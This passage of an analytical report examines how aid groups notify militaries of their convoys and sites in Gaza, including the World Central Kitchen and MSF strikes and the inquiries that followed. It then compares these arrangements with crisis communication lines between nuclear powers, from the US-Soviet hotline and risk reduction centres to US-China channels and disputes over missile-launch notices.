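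As in Idlib, nobody knows how often bombs hit similar buildings that were not on the list. The list probably prevented some planned strikes, since checking it was part of the routine, and probably had much less effect on dynamic ones. The most direct evidence would be separate counts of the planned and dynamic strikes that planners cancelled or moved because the list showed a clinic nearby, but only the coalition has the records to produce them.

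## Notified aid convoys and buildings in Gaza

Aid groups in Yemen mainly had to worry about the coalition's aircraft. In Gaza, Israel also has troops on the ground and controls the crossings, so an aid group needs the military to let it move as well as not to attack it. Israel invaded the territory after Hamas, the armed group that ruled it, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. A ceasefire took effect on 10 October 2025, but Israeli strikes have continued.

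### Sites and movements

Aid groups send their details to the Coordination and Liaison Administration (CLA). The CLA is part of COGAT, the Israeli defence ministry unit that handles civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories. Some groups also inform the UN.

For a fixed site already in use, such as a warehouse or a guest house, the group sends coordinates and sometimes photographs, but does not request approval. A journey needs Israel's approval, so the group fills in a template with the task, the vehicles, the route, and the names and photographs of everyone travelling. The CLA translates the approved plan and passes it to Southern Command, the regional headquarters that runs operations in Gaza. Israel can refuse the journey, approve it late, or approve it and then hold the convoy at a checkpoint.

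Grace (2023) warned in *When Security Risk Management and Technology Collide* that notification could become a tool for controlling access if an armed party delayed its acknowledgements. In Gaza, Israel exercises that control officially. During the 78-day full blockade that Israel imposed on 2 March 2025, the UN and its partners planned 555 coordinated movements. Israel denied 337 and facilitated 170, according to OCHA.

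The permission system creates its own danger, because soldiers may treat a vehicle that moves without approval as a threat. On 18 November 2023, MSF tried to take 137 people south from Gaza City in a convoy of five marked vehicles. Israel had agreed to the trip, but the soldiers at the checkpoint did not know about the final approval and kept the convoy waiting for hours. The staff heard gunfire and turned back. On the way, someone fired on the convoy and two people died.

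MSF told Human Rights Watch that it had informed the CLA of the return and stayed in contact throughout. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) says that soldiers had warned the convoy that they could not coordinate a return at that hour. It says that other troops then saw vehicles driving the wrong way along a one-way evacuation route and fired warning shots, which may have ricocheted. MSF's staff said that snipers and tanks had aimed at the vehicles.

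MSF and the Israeli military disagree about the shooting, but their accounts of the notifications and approvals are compatible. MSF had notified the CLA of the return but Israel had not approved it, so the troops on the road regarded the convoy as unauthorised. Even by the military's account, the problems began when nobody told the checkpoint about an earlier Israeli approval.

### The World Central Kitchen convoy

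World Central Kitchen (WCK), an American food charity, had a very good relationship with the CLA, which called it a model for other aid groups. On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones destroyed three WCK vehicles and killed seven people.

The fullest account is the *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), which Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, wrote for the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT). One of the dead, Zomi Frankcom, was Australian. Binskin had no power to compel evidence, but Israel let him interview senior officers and watch 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound.

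That day a ship was due to bring food to a jetty on Gaza's coast. Eight hired trucks were to take it to a warehouse in Deir al-Balah, escorted by WCK's own vehicles. WCK had worked out the plan with the CLA over several days, and a senior Israeli commander was at the jetty. Southern Command issued an order for the delivery, but it dealt mainly with the jetty. An annex covering the vehicles' movements before and after their time there went out some hours later.

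The convoy's details never reached the brigade in the area or the drone operators. VOA (2024) reported that officers had overlooked a message listing the convoy's vehicles. Binskin left open whether the annex had got no further than a headquarters or had arrived without anyone reading it properly.

The trucks finished loading at about 8.30 p.m. and then waited for permission to leave. On the way to the warehouse, a local guard on top of the third truck fired into the air. World Central Kitchen (WCK) did not allow its security staff to carry weapons, and nobody had told the Israeli military's Coordination and Liaison Administration (CLA) to expect armed guards. The brigade's fire support commander saw the shot on the drone video and concluded that Hamas was hijacking the convoy.

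The brigade tried to check by contacting the CLA, which could not reach the convoy but eventually got through to WCK's headquarters in the United States. When headquarters contacted a colleague at the warehouse by WhatsApp, the colleague replied that the guards had "fake guns". These exchanges seem to have continued after the drones fired.

At the warehouse, 15 to 20 people, including two to four gunmen, moved around the escort vehicles for about ten minutes. The brigade asked for permission to strike, and higher command refused because the aid trucks were too close. The division commander also said there should be no more strikes around aid convoys that night. Then a drone operator thought he saw a driver put a gun into one of WCK's vehicles. The military later told reporters it was probably a bag (Michigan Public, 2024).

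The guards drove north, and a drone followed them for about three minutes until up to four gunmen got out and entered another building. The brigade let them go because it had too little time to strike. The three WCK vehicles drove towards the coast with no armed men in them. Brigade staff decided that these vehicles had become legitimate targets once they were away from the trucks, although strikes in that area required the division commander's approval and he had not given it.

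The drones hit the first vehicle at 11.09 p.m. and the other two over the next four minutes. Survivors of the first strike ran to the second vehicle, and survivors of the second ran to the third, where everyone died. According to Binskin's interviews, the military learned of its mistake from social media about an hour later.

Officers said the drones' cameras could not pick up the WCK logos on the roofs at night. MSF's flags at Kunduz had the same weakness. A bigger failure was that, after the first strike, the brigade did not identify each of the other two vehicles afresh, as Israel's own rules required. Binskin attributes one death to the original misidentification and the other six to that violation.

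The missing annex might not have saved the convoy by itself. With it, the brigade would have known that the vehicles belonged to WCK, but the brigade believed Hamas had taken over the convoy, and hijacked vehicles would also have matched the list. The officers needed to hear from someone inside the vehicles to abandon that theory. Binskin thought a live link between the CLA and the aid workers would probably have cleared up the confusion quickly.

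### A three-day inquiry and a two-year wait

The military gave the case to its Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism, a body outside the chain of command. A small team led by a retired major general started on 2 April and reported on 4 April. The military's chief of staff then dismissed the fire support commander and the brigade's chief of staff, and reprimanded the commanders of the brigade, the division and Southern Command.

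Binskin called this timely and appropriate, and doubted that Australia could have disciplined officers as fast. But the fast investigation left gaps. The investigators had not spoken to WCK or to Solace Global, the British security company that lost three men. The public statement did not explain that the convoy's plan had not reached the brigade. It also left out the guards' vehicle, so outsiders could not see why anyone had suspected the convoy.

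WCK demanded an independent commission, saying that the Israeli military "cannot credibly investigate its own failure in Gaza". Binskin's review was the closest equivalent. He concluded that the military had not knowingly attacked WCK. The attempts to contact the charity support this conclusion, since officers who wanted to kill aid workers would have had little reason to ask who was in the convoy. But he depended on what Israel chose to show him, and the video had no sound, so it did not reveal what the officers said to each other before they fired. He also noted British press reports that the senior brigade officer involved had signed a letter in January 2024 calling for limits on aid to Gaza. He left that matter to the Military Advocate General, the military's top lawyer.

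Binskin expected a decision within a month or two of the findings being completed. The military announced it on 19 August 2026, more than two years after the strike. The chief military prosecutor made the decision because the Military Advocate General had stepped aside over a past professional acquaintance with one of the people involved. The prosecutor found "serious failures" but no reasonable suspicion of a crime, and closed the case.

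In 2026 the IDF listed the vehicles' departure from the agreed route among the reasons troops mistook the passengers for Hamas fighters. This differs from what the head of the inquiry told Binskin in 2024, which was that the departure had played no part because nobody noticed it until later in the investigation. Binskin also found that the brigade had decided to strike before the vehicles turned south along the coast. The IDF's 2026 account describes attempts to reach WCK as "unsuccessful" and omits the headquarters that answered.

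World Central Kitchen (2026) accused the military of shifting the blame and repeated its call for an independent commission. Australia, Britain and Canada said in a joint statement (DFAT, 2026) that they had pressed Israel for more than two years to hold those responsible to account. Israel's foreign ministry defended closing the probe and said the country was "deeply committed to international law", according to Cyprus Mail's *Israel defends decision to close probe into Amalthea aid worker killings* (2026).

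### Eight other strikes

Stars and Stripes (2024) reported in the week of the strike that aid groups had been warning for months that the coordination system was broken. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch described seven other attacks on aid convoys or buildings whose details Israel had received. Israel warned none of the aid groups before the attacks.

| Date | What was hit | What Israel had received | Deaths | Israel's explanation |
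|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Nov 2023 | MSF convoy, Gaza City | Plan for the trip south, then news of the return | 2 | In 2026: warning shots, possibly a ricochet |
| 9 Dec 2023 | Guest house of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees | Coordinates, most recently that day | 0 | Naval gunfire, in error |
| 8 Jan 2024 | MSF shelter, Khan Younis | Coordinates, regularly | 1 | Denied to the press; to MSF, collateral damage |
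| 18 Jan 2024 | Guest house of the International Rescue Committee (IRC) and Medical Aid for Palestinians (MAP) | Coordinates, twice | 0 | Six different explanations |
| 5 Feb 2024 | UNRWA food convoy at an agreed holding point | Plan and current position | 0 | Acknowledged; promised "prevention measures" |
| 20 Feb 2024 | MSF guest house, Khan Younis | Coordinates | 2 | In 2024: "terror activity"; in 2026: troops lacked current information |
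| 8 Mar 2024 | Home of an aid worker, al-Zuwaida | Coordinates and photographs | 3 | Aimed at a Hamas member |

Just Security counts eight such strikes by combining this list with a New York Times investigation, *Israel's failure to hold its fire on aid groups*. The investigation covered six aid groups, according to The New Arab's *Aid workers in Gaza targeted by Israeli military despite sharing location* (2024).

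Israel told the Times that it had safeguarded thousands of aid convoys. If so, the nine strikes would be a small share, but they are only the ones that outsiders managed to document. All nine hit the UN or international charities, which have press offices and governments behind them. Strikes on small Palestinian charities might have gone undocumented.

The cases also went wrong in different ways. At the MSF guest house, the soldiers who fired apparently didn't know what the building was. At the home in al-Zuwaida, Israel says it hit the man it was aiming at, so a perfect notification system could have told planners who else lived there but would not have made the building off-limits. They would still have had to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military value of the target.

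### What the aid groups heard afterwards

Mousa Shawwa was the logistics coordinator of American Near East Refugee Aid (Anera). The charity had emailed Israel the coordinates and photographs of his home in al-Zuwaida, and in October 2023 Israeli officials confirmed that the location was being "processed" in their system. On 4 March 2024, Anera sent its list, including Shawwa's home, again at the military's request. Four days later, a bomb destroyed the top floor, killing Shawwa and his brother-in-law. Shawwa's six-year-old son died of his injuries 11 days later.

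The military told the Times that it had targeted a Hamas member who took part in the October 7 attack, and that it expected to examine the incident. Anera said it had received no information about who was targeted or why, and asked for an independent investigation. Anera's case was not among the five the military announced in August 2026.

Before the strike on the IRC and MAP guest house, an Israeli official had confirmed by text message that the house was still safe, and British officials had checked that it was on the military's list. Afterwards the charities were told at different times that the military had not been operating there, that a bomb had a faulty tail fin, that the bomb was meant for something nearby, and that what hit the house was a piece of an aircraft's fuselage. UN weapons experts who visited the site concluded that it was a 1,000-pound American-made bomb. The military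 then told the Times that it had not struck the location.

MSF waited longest for an answer after asking the military's lawyers to review the convoy shooting and the February strike on its guest house. It later petitioned Israel's High Court because they had not replied. MSF's *Gaza* (2026) describes "two years of silence" before both cases were closed. MSF wants an impartial body to review them.

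In 2024 the IDF told Sky News that troops had identified the MSF guest house as a place of "terror activity". By 2026 it had dropped that claim and said instead that troops on a road behind the building had seen a dark window overlooking their route and fired one shell through it, without up-to-date information that the building belonged to MSF. MSF's sign was on the front, where the troops could not see it. The IDF treats the darkness and lack of movement as grounds for suspicion, but 64 people sheltering indoors near a battle on a winter night might well keep the lights off. MSF says its investigation also found bullet marks from a tank's smaller guns, which a single shell would not explain.

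The military found no basis for a criminal inquiry and told commanders to consider disciplinary measures. It conceded, however, that the information it held had not reached the soldiers. The same failure occurred with the WCK convoy six weeks later.

### Israel's reforms and its case against armed groups

After the WCK strike, the military changed its rules for approving strikes, and senior officers began briefing troops in person before they deployed. Southern Command and the CLA set up a joint cell where aid groups could attend daily and weekly planning meetings, but the cell does not direct live operations. Binskin could not judge the other internal changes because officers gave him few specifics. After Kunduz, by contrast, the Americans had announced that aircraft would carry the no-strike list.

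None of this gave aid workers a way to talk to the military during an emergency. Just Security urged Israel to lift its ban on two-way radios and satellite phones for aid groups. Binskin recommended reliable live communications, markings visible at night, and sharing vehicles' GPS positions with the military. Sharing GPS positions would help an honest drone operator a great deal, but a group that doubts the operator's honesty would be constantly revealing its staff's exact location.

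Israel argues that the channel cannot work properly while Hamas and other armed groups use aid vehicles and protected buildings. The WCK case gives this some support, since the guards were armed and Binskin could not rule out that WCK had unknowingly hired a firm with links to Hamas. But the head of the inquiry confirmed that the brigade had identified the gunmen as Hamas from drone video alone, and an armed guard looks much the same on video as an armed hijacker.

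A strike in Gaza City on 21 November 2026 shows how hard these claims are to check. It killed three men in a vehicle containing packaged food and papers with WCK's logo. A witness said the vehicle was about to stop and hand out food to children, according to Reuters' *Israeli strike kills three in vehicle distributing aid in Gaza, witnesses say* (2026). WCK said it had no connection to the vehicle. The next day the Israeli military identified the dead as members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas, and said the vehicle carried supplies for fighters. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF identifies three Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists targeted in Gaza aid truck* adds that one of the men had been an aid worker but lost the job after Israel exposed him.

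Both accounts could be partly true, since members of an armed group can hand out food. A logo on a box proves little about who is driving, but WCK could say at once that the vehicle was not its own, so nobody had to argue over whether Israel had ignored a notification.

### The medics at Tel al-Sultan

On 23 March 2025, Israeli troops lying in ambush at Tel al-Sultan, in southern Gaza, fired on ambulances, a fire engine and a UN vehicle in three separate shootings, killing 15 people. The military first said that the vehicles had approached suspiciously without headlights or emergency signals. PBS's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* reports that the military withdrew that claim after footage emerged of the vehicles driving slowly with their emergency lights flashing and logos visible.

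The IDF states that six of the dead belonged to Hamas, and that troops later crushed the vehicles and covered the bodies with metal mesh. It does not say whether anyone had notified the military of these journeys. The video showed what was in front of the troops, which no notification could have done.

Prosecutors have opened a criminal investigation into the Tel al-Sultan incident. They opened another into the deaths of two Palestine Red Crescent paramedics in January 2024. The Red Crescent had coordinated the paramedics' ambulance trip to reach a wounded child, Hind Rajab. The military cited alleged failures in that coordination. Of the five incidents the military decided in August 2026, only the two involving Palestinian ambulances went to criminal investigators. The other three involved international charities.

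### Coordination since the ceasefire

Aid groups still need Israel's agreement for convoys to the crossings and for journeys in or near areas where its troops remain. OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Update 342* and *Gaza Humanitarian Response* (2026) give counts for two ordinary weeks, which can be compared with the blockade.

| Period | Missions planned | Facilitated | Approved but impeded | Denied |
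|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade from 2 March 2025 (78 days) | 555 | 170 (31%) | 28 (5%) | 337 (61%) |
| 12–18 November 2025 | 51 | 27 (53%) | 15 (29%) | 4 (8%) |
| 20–26 February 2026 | 55 | 32 (58%) | 15 (27%) | 7 (13%) |

Refusals have fallen sharply since the blockade, but more than four in ten planned missions still did not go smoothly. Days after the last of these counts, UN OCHA's *Humanitarian movements suspended as crossings into Gaza close* (2026) reported that a wider regional escalation had halted movements altogether. By July, convoys from the crossings had to use a single approved route, which was often congested and exposed them to looting, according to the Logistics Cluster (2026), the UN-led service that organises transport for aid groups.

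Israel's own figures look better. COGAT's *Exposing the Gaza Aid Disinformation Cycle* lists 1,251 medical requests and 104 denials, or 8 percent, which is close to the UN's denial rate for November 2025. Israel and the UN differ mainly over missions that Israel approved and then delayed, which are not counted as denials.

Israel has also become stricter about which groups may work in Gaza. COGAT says it gives priority to the UN and registered international organisations throughout the coordination process, according to TPS-IL's *Israel sends Gaza weekly four times its needs in aid shipments* (2026). Israel says it tightened its vetting because Hamas had infiltrated many aid groups. JNS's *Israel rejects international claims it restricts medical aid to Gaza* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 21 countries, most of them European, objected that the vetting would hinder aid. An aid group that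 shares its staff list to keep its staff safe is therefore giving it to a government that also decides whether the group may operate.

### Suspended deliveries and absent staff

Aid groups showed their distrust by stopping work. WCK suspended its operations in Gaza for about four weeks after the strike, and Anera paused too. Together they had been providing 300,000 meals a day. After naval gunfire hit UNRWA's convoy in February 2024, the agency and its partners halted aid to northern Gaza for 19 days, affecting 200,000 people. Six medical workers left Gaza after the bomb at the IRC and MAP guest house.

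The attacks also kept some aid workers from coming, a loss that is harder to count. A senior employee of one group whose guest house came under attack told Human Rights Watch that he would not send more staff, because "I cannot rely on deconfliction as a way of keeping them safe". WCK resumed work on 29 April 2024 without confirmation that the military had changed its procedures, because it judged that the danger of people starving outweighed the danger to its workers. By August it had still not sent its international staff back. Like MSF in Yemen, it resumed work because people needed aid, so the resumption is poor evidence that the reforms had reassured anyone.

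### A portal for reporting strikes

In response to the Gaza strikes, Ulbricht and Weiner, the Stanford lawyers, proposed in Just Security a single international portal where any aid group that has given notice can report being hit, in any war. A report would state when, how and to whom the group had sent its notification, what reply it received, and what happened in the attack. They suggest OCHA as the operator. If the group agreed, the operator would pass the report to the warring parties. It would also publish anonymous totals, as the World Health Organization does for attacks on health care.

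After a strike, the military would first investigate itself, tell the aid groups what it had fixed, and consider paying compensation. If it kept hitting notified groups and failed to correct itself, an outside body would take over, such as a UN Board of Inquiry, a UN commission, or an international court.

The portal would cost less than most proposals in this field, and it would help small local groups that cannot run a publicity campaign. It would have given Anera and MSF a standard way to put their evidence on record within days. However, it would not include the military's side of events, which nearly all the unanswered questions in Gaza were about. To calculate a rate, the operator would also need the number of notified sites, which OCHA already has wherever it runs the notification system.

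Ulbricht and Weiner acknowledge that OCHA might need more staff and money to run the portal. They also see several obstacles to the second step. Votes in UN bodies can block a commission, and a hostile government can ignore its findings. Israel has not accepted the authority of the standing fact-finding commission that MSF turned to after Kunduz. Courts are slow and often lack jurisdiction.

The proposal is also vague about when the first step has failed. Israel would say that it has investigated itself throughout, since the mechanism that investigated the WCK case in three days also handled the MSF cases. Someone would have to declare that a military was unwilling to reform, and OCHA would risk its working relationship with the army whose approval its convoys need by doing so. A fixed deadline would remove most of that judgement. If a military had 90 days to tell the aid group what had happened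 and what it had changed, Israel would have met at least the first requirement for WCK, but missed the deadline for MSF's guest house by more than two years.

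## Crisis lines between the nuclear powers

The nuclear powers have set up lines to one another that should work at any hour, because a government whose radar picks up a rival's missile may have only minutes to work out what it is. Aid groups in Gaza, by comparison, waited months or years for an army to explain a strike. Staff use some of the lines between nuclear powers every day, as American and Russian officers did in Syria. Leaders keep others for emergencies and learn only in a crisis whether the other side will answer.

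### The hotline and the rules at sea

The United States and the Soviet Union created their hotline in a memorandum of 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis (Institute for Security and Technology, *Use-Cases of Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications*, 2024). It was a telegraph link, not the red telephone of popular myth. Text gave leaders time to read a message carefully before replying (Freeman and McFarland, *Seatbelts for Speeders*, 2026).

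Washington used its direct link to Moscow in 1967 to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Soviet leaders might have taken as hostile, according to The Watch's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to ‘deconflict and de-escalate’* (2025). Freeman and McFarland say the link was used dozens of times during the Cold War. In 1983 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called it "invaluable in major crises".

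Hotline messages were rare and came from national leaders, so the recipient knew they were urgent. But most dangerous encounters between the two militaries were too minor to justify using the hotline. By the late 1960s American and Soviet warships were shadowing each other at close range, aircraft were buzzing ships, and some vessels had collided.

The American navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet navy's commander, Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It barred crews from simulating attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Ships on surveillance had to keep a safe distance and signal their manoeuvres. Each navy normally had to give three to five days' warning of anything that would endanger shipping, such as a missile firing.

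After a collision or near miss, the navies exchanged information through their naval attachés. Delegations met once a year to review each incident. A captain who had been harassed could expect his complaint to reach professionals on the other side privately within a year. The reviews continued in the early 1980s, when most other military contacts had stopped. Nobody knows how many collisions they prevented, but they gave both navies a reason to keep talking regardless of relations between their governments.

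### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Warner later became a senator, and in the early 1980s he and Senator Sam Nunn led a group that wanted something more ambitious for nuclear weapons. In 1983 the group proposed centres that would watch around the clock for anything that might lead to a nuclear incident, and where the two sides could also discuss doctrine and handle nuclear terrorism (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, 2023).

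Two incidents that autumn gave the idea some urgency. On 26 September the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and one colonel, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. In November a NATO exercise alarmed Moscow enough that it raised the readiness of its forces.

The agreement of 15 September 1987 was much narrower than the senators' plan. CIA reports from the talks show that the American delegation proposed several roles and the Soviet side insisted on keeping to nuclear matters, although some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of trimming the plan to limit Congress's influence. The State Department runs the American centre and the defence ministry runs the one in Moscow. The centres mainly passed on notifications that other treaties required, starting with those for missile launches and those under the treaty on intermediate-range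 missiles.

The centres probably benefited from their narrow job, because it gave the staff daily work. They exchanged 1,800 messages in the first year. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, the total passed 25,000. The American centre also took on other partners and subjects, and in 2022 it exchanged about 5,000 notifications in all, only 12 of which were classed as service and miscellaneous messages. The American and Russian staff also test their line with human contact every two hours.

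On a web page archived in 2012, the State Department's NRRC described how its watch officers handle notifications. The agency that holds the information drafts each notification, using standard wording and structure that the treaty partners have agreed in advance. A watch officer proofreads the draft and checks it against the treaty, and other staff review it again. The centre then sends it within a time window set by the agency or the treaty, always in English, and the recipient translates it.

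Incoming messages follow the same path in reverse. A Russian-speaking officer is always on duty to translate them, and software can translate some because their wording is fixed. The officer then sends the English version to the agencies concerned. If a message is urgent, the officer phones military and intelligence agencies before the written version is ready.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov regard such messages as authorised in advance. The two governments have already negotiated what each will say and when, so no senior official has to decide on the day whether to talk to the other side.

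The centres' best-known message was a free-form one sent on 11 September 2001, when the United States had put its forces on a higher alert and the Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to report the alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia". We don't know how Moscow would have reacted without the message, but the centre's line, which staff had been testing all day, worked when they needed it.

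In 1995, Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Russian radar operators saw an unexplained launch, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have arrived if it had gone through the Russian centre. That is plausible, since the centre is inside the defence ministry, but someone would still have had to pass the notice on to the radar crews. In Kunduz and Gaza, too, armies received information that never reached the people who needed it.

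The model is harder to apply to cyber incidents. The United States and Russia began exchanging notices about them in 2013, and the American centre later did the same with European partners, first using that arrangement for the SolarWinds hack in 2020. From 2017 to 2022 the centre handled 26 cyber notices, a tiny fraction of its traffic. A government loses little by announcing a missile launch, which is visible and defined by treaty, but reporting a cyber incident may require it to reveal a weakness or accuse somebody.

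### What is left of the exchange with Russia

Russia suspended New START in February 2023, and the United States kept sending its notifications voluntarily until June. Late that year, American officials told Time that Russia's notifications would probably fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 level. The treaty expired in February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. On 28 September, after those six months had passed, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

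The United States and Russia still notify each other of missile launches. A 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. In August 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said it still gave the United States such notices on a reciprocal basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). RT belongs to the Russian state, but Washington could easily have contradicted the claim if it were false. The centres are also still staffed around the clock, according to Al-Sayed's *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026), which discusses them as a possible model for AI.

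The line is open, but it now carries very little of what it was built to carry. The two-hourly tests preserve the part of the centres' value that came from practice. The rest came from data that gave each side a regular picture of the other's forces, which it could check with its own satellites, and the two sides no longer exchange that data.

### Washington's lines to Beijing

The United States and China have signed several agreements of this kind. In January 1998 they concluded the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Unlike the American–Soviet agreement of 1972, it did not set rules for ships' conduct. In 2014 the two governments added non-binding rules and an understanding that they would notify each other of major military activities. They had also announced a secure phone link between their presidents in April 1998,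 and in February 2008 they agreed on the Defense Telephone Link between their defence ministries.

To use the U.S.-China crisis hotline, one government asks the other for a call or video conference between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*. Officials may talk sooner if they want to.

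The table combines the cases in Fortune with those in Freeman and McFarland's history. Several of the American calls did not use the formal lines, some of which did not yet exist.

| Year | Event | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Clinton calls Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days; China suspends military contacts |
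| 2001 | US spy plane and Chinese fighter collide | US ambassador calls the foreign ministry | Answer after 12 hours |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | Pentagon calls | Phone rings unanswered; officials talk about 24 hours later |
| 2016 | Chinese ship seizes a US underwater drone | Radio messages ask for its return | Ship acknowledges them, then ignores them |
| 2020 | Beijing fears a US attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley talks to his counterpart | Call goes through |
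| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Defence secretary and Milley try to reach their counterparts | No contact |
| 2023 | US jet shoots down a Chinese balloon | Defence secretary Lloyd Austin requests a call | Defence minister refuses |

After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, China also cancelled talks meant to continue between crises, including those between regional commanders and meetings under the maritime agreement. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that November to resume a range of dialogues. The Chinese balloon crossed the United States less than three months later.

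China stopped its routine contacts with the Pentagon when the two militaries most needed them. The American and Soviet navies had treated their annual review as a technical matter and mostly kept it out of politics. Beijing has used its meetings with the Pentagon as a political signal, and cancelling them is an easy way to show anger.

### Two readings of the silence

Many American officials think the crisis lines with China do not work. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defence, told senators in February 2023 that the Chinese military "is not answering that call". He accused Beijing of closing channels to show displeasure and reopening them to show pleasure.

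The equipment works. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 line for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for their holiday greetings. When Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to get back to them once their leaders were ready to talk, and then nothing happened. Testing the line every two hours would not have revealed that the people answering had no authority to discuss such matters.

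Analysts of China attribute the silence to how Beijing makes decisions and how it views hotlines. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which orders flow down but information rarely flows up. Officials do not want to speak to Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. A junior officer who spoke on his own initiative could face accusations of foreign influence. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told the Associated Press that the real difference was over what hotlines are for.

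Chinese leaders also suspect that a hotline helps the side that caused the trouble. Freeman and McFarland compare the Chinese view to giving seatbelts to speeders. Beijing wants American spy planes and warships to leave the area near China, and a line for explaining accidents would let them operate there at less risk. The line would mostly benefit the United States, because American forces patrol off China's coast far more than Chinese forces patrol off America's. Over Syria, by contrast, the American and Russian air forces shared the same airspace, so both needed warnings.

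The suspicion has some logic, but a dangerous encounter can escalate even when one side is entirely to blame. The Soviet Union also resented American ships and aircraft near its coasts, yet it signed the 1972 agreement. According to Hu Bo of Peking University, one reason for the difference is that the superpowers were militarily balanced, whereas China has been the weaker side and so feels less able to be open.

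Freeman and McFarland add a less defensive motive. Chinese military writers treat crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, so Beijing would lose an opportunity if a quick call calmed everyone down.

Slow collective decision-making could explain the delays of 12 and 24 hours in 2001 and 2009, and perhaps Jiang's silence in 1999. But the refusal in 2023 was deliberate, and China's defence ministry publicly explained it by saying that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". The successful call in 2020 suggests that the bureaucracy can manage a conversation when the leadership wants one. Beijing feared an American attack at the time and had something to gain from hearing Milley deny it, and informal contacts between former officials and experts had already passed its worries to the Pentagon. In most of the other cases, the Americans wanted to explain themselves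 to Chinese officials who were not eager to listen.

Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks whose proposal Freeman and McFarland discuss, suggests a text-based line on which a junior official can confirm that a message has arrived without replying to it. This would help a good deal if the problem is a slow system, because Washington would at least know that Beijing had received the message, just as an aid group in Yemen knew when the coalition had acknowledged its form. It would do little if the problem is a leader who thinks the message is an excuse.

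### A dispute over launch notices

Routine notices might suit China better than urgent calls, since its leaders could approve the format once and leave the rest to staff. Gottemoeller and Zhukov make this case for all five nuclear powers recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest starting with missile launches. They note that China argued in 2023 for putting crisis prevention before crisis control.

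China and Russia already have an agreement on notifying each other of missile launches. Under agreements from 1996 and 1997, China, Russia and three Central Asian states also limit military activity near their shared borders, exchange data on their forces and carry out inspections. China can therefore handle routine notifications with a partner it trusts, especially when the same agreement restricts that partner's forces.

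China's practice of notifying the United States about missile launches is more limited. On 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. A State Department official complained that China had given only a few hours' notice and too little detail, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026). The country's defence ministry said the advance notice showed China's "openness and transparency", according to Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026).

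In August the United States and 40 other countries asked every state to give at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches, including the missile's class and the planned time, area and direction, according to Sputnik's *美國及另外40國呼籲對發射彈道導彈進行提前通報* (2026). A Global Times editorial, reprinted by People's Daily Online as *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (2026), replied that Washington wanted to control China's nuclear forces, and that some analysts saw the longer notice period as a way to probe military secrets.

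The editorial is right that a day's warning gives American ships and aircraft time to get into position and watch the test. Russia and the United States accept this exposure because each gets the same warning from the other. China tests long-range missiles over the open Pacific much less often than the United States does, so under a similar arrangement it might gain more information than it gave away. The two sides already share some common ground, because China did send a notice and they are arguing about how early it should come and how much detail it should include.

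### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

In early November 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met China's defence minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia. Hegseth announced that they had agreed to set up military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise", with details to follow. American and Chinese officers had met in Shanghai that April under the maritime agreement. Freeman and McFarland called the announcement a ritual that was unlikely to have any practical effect. They noted that negotiations on crisis lines usually follow a period of tension, because Beijing finds the talks useful for repairing relations whether or not it means to use the lines.

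At the Washington summit of September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Chinese statement gave few details, as the Associated Press observed in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It did not make clear whether the memorandum would create a new line or change how the existing ones work. A deadline shorter than 48 hours, or a duty to confirm receipt, would be an improvement.

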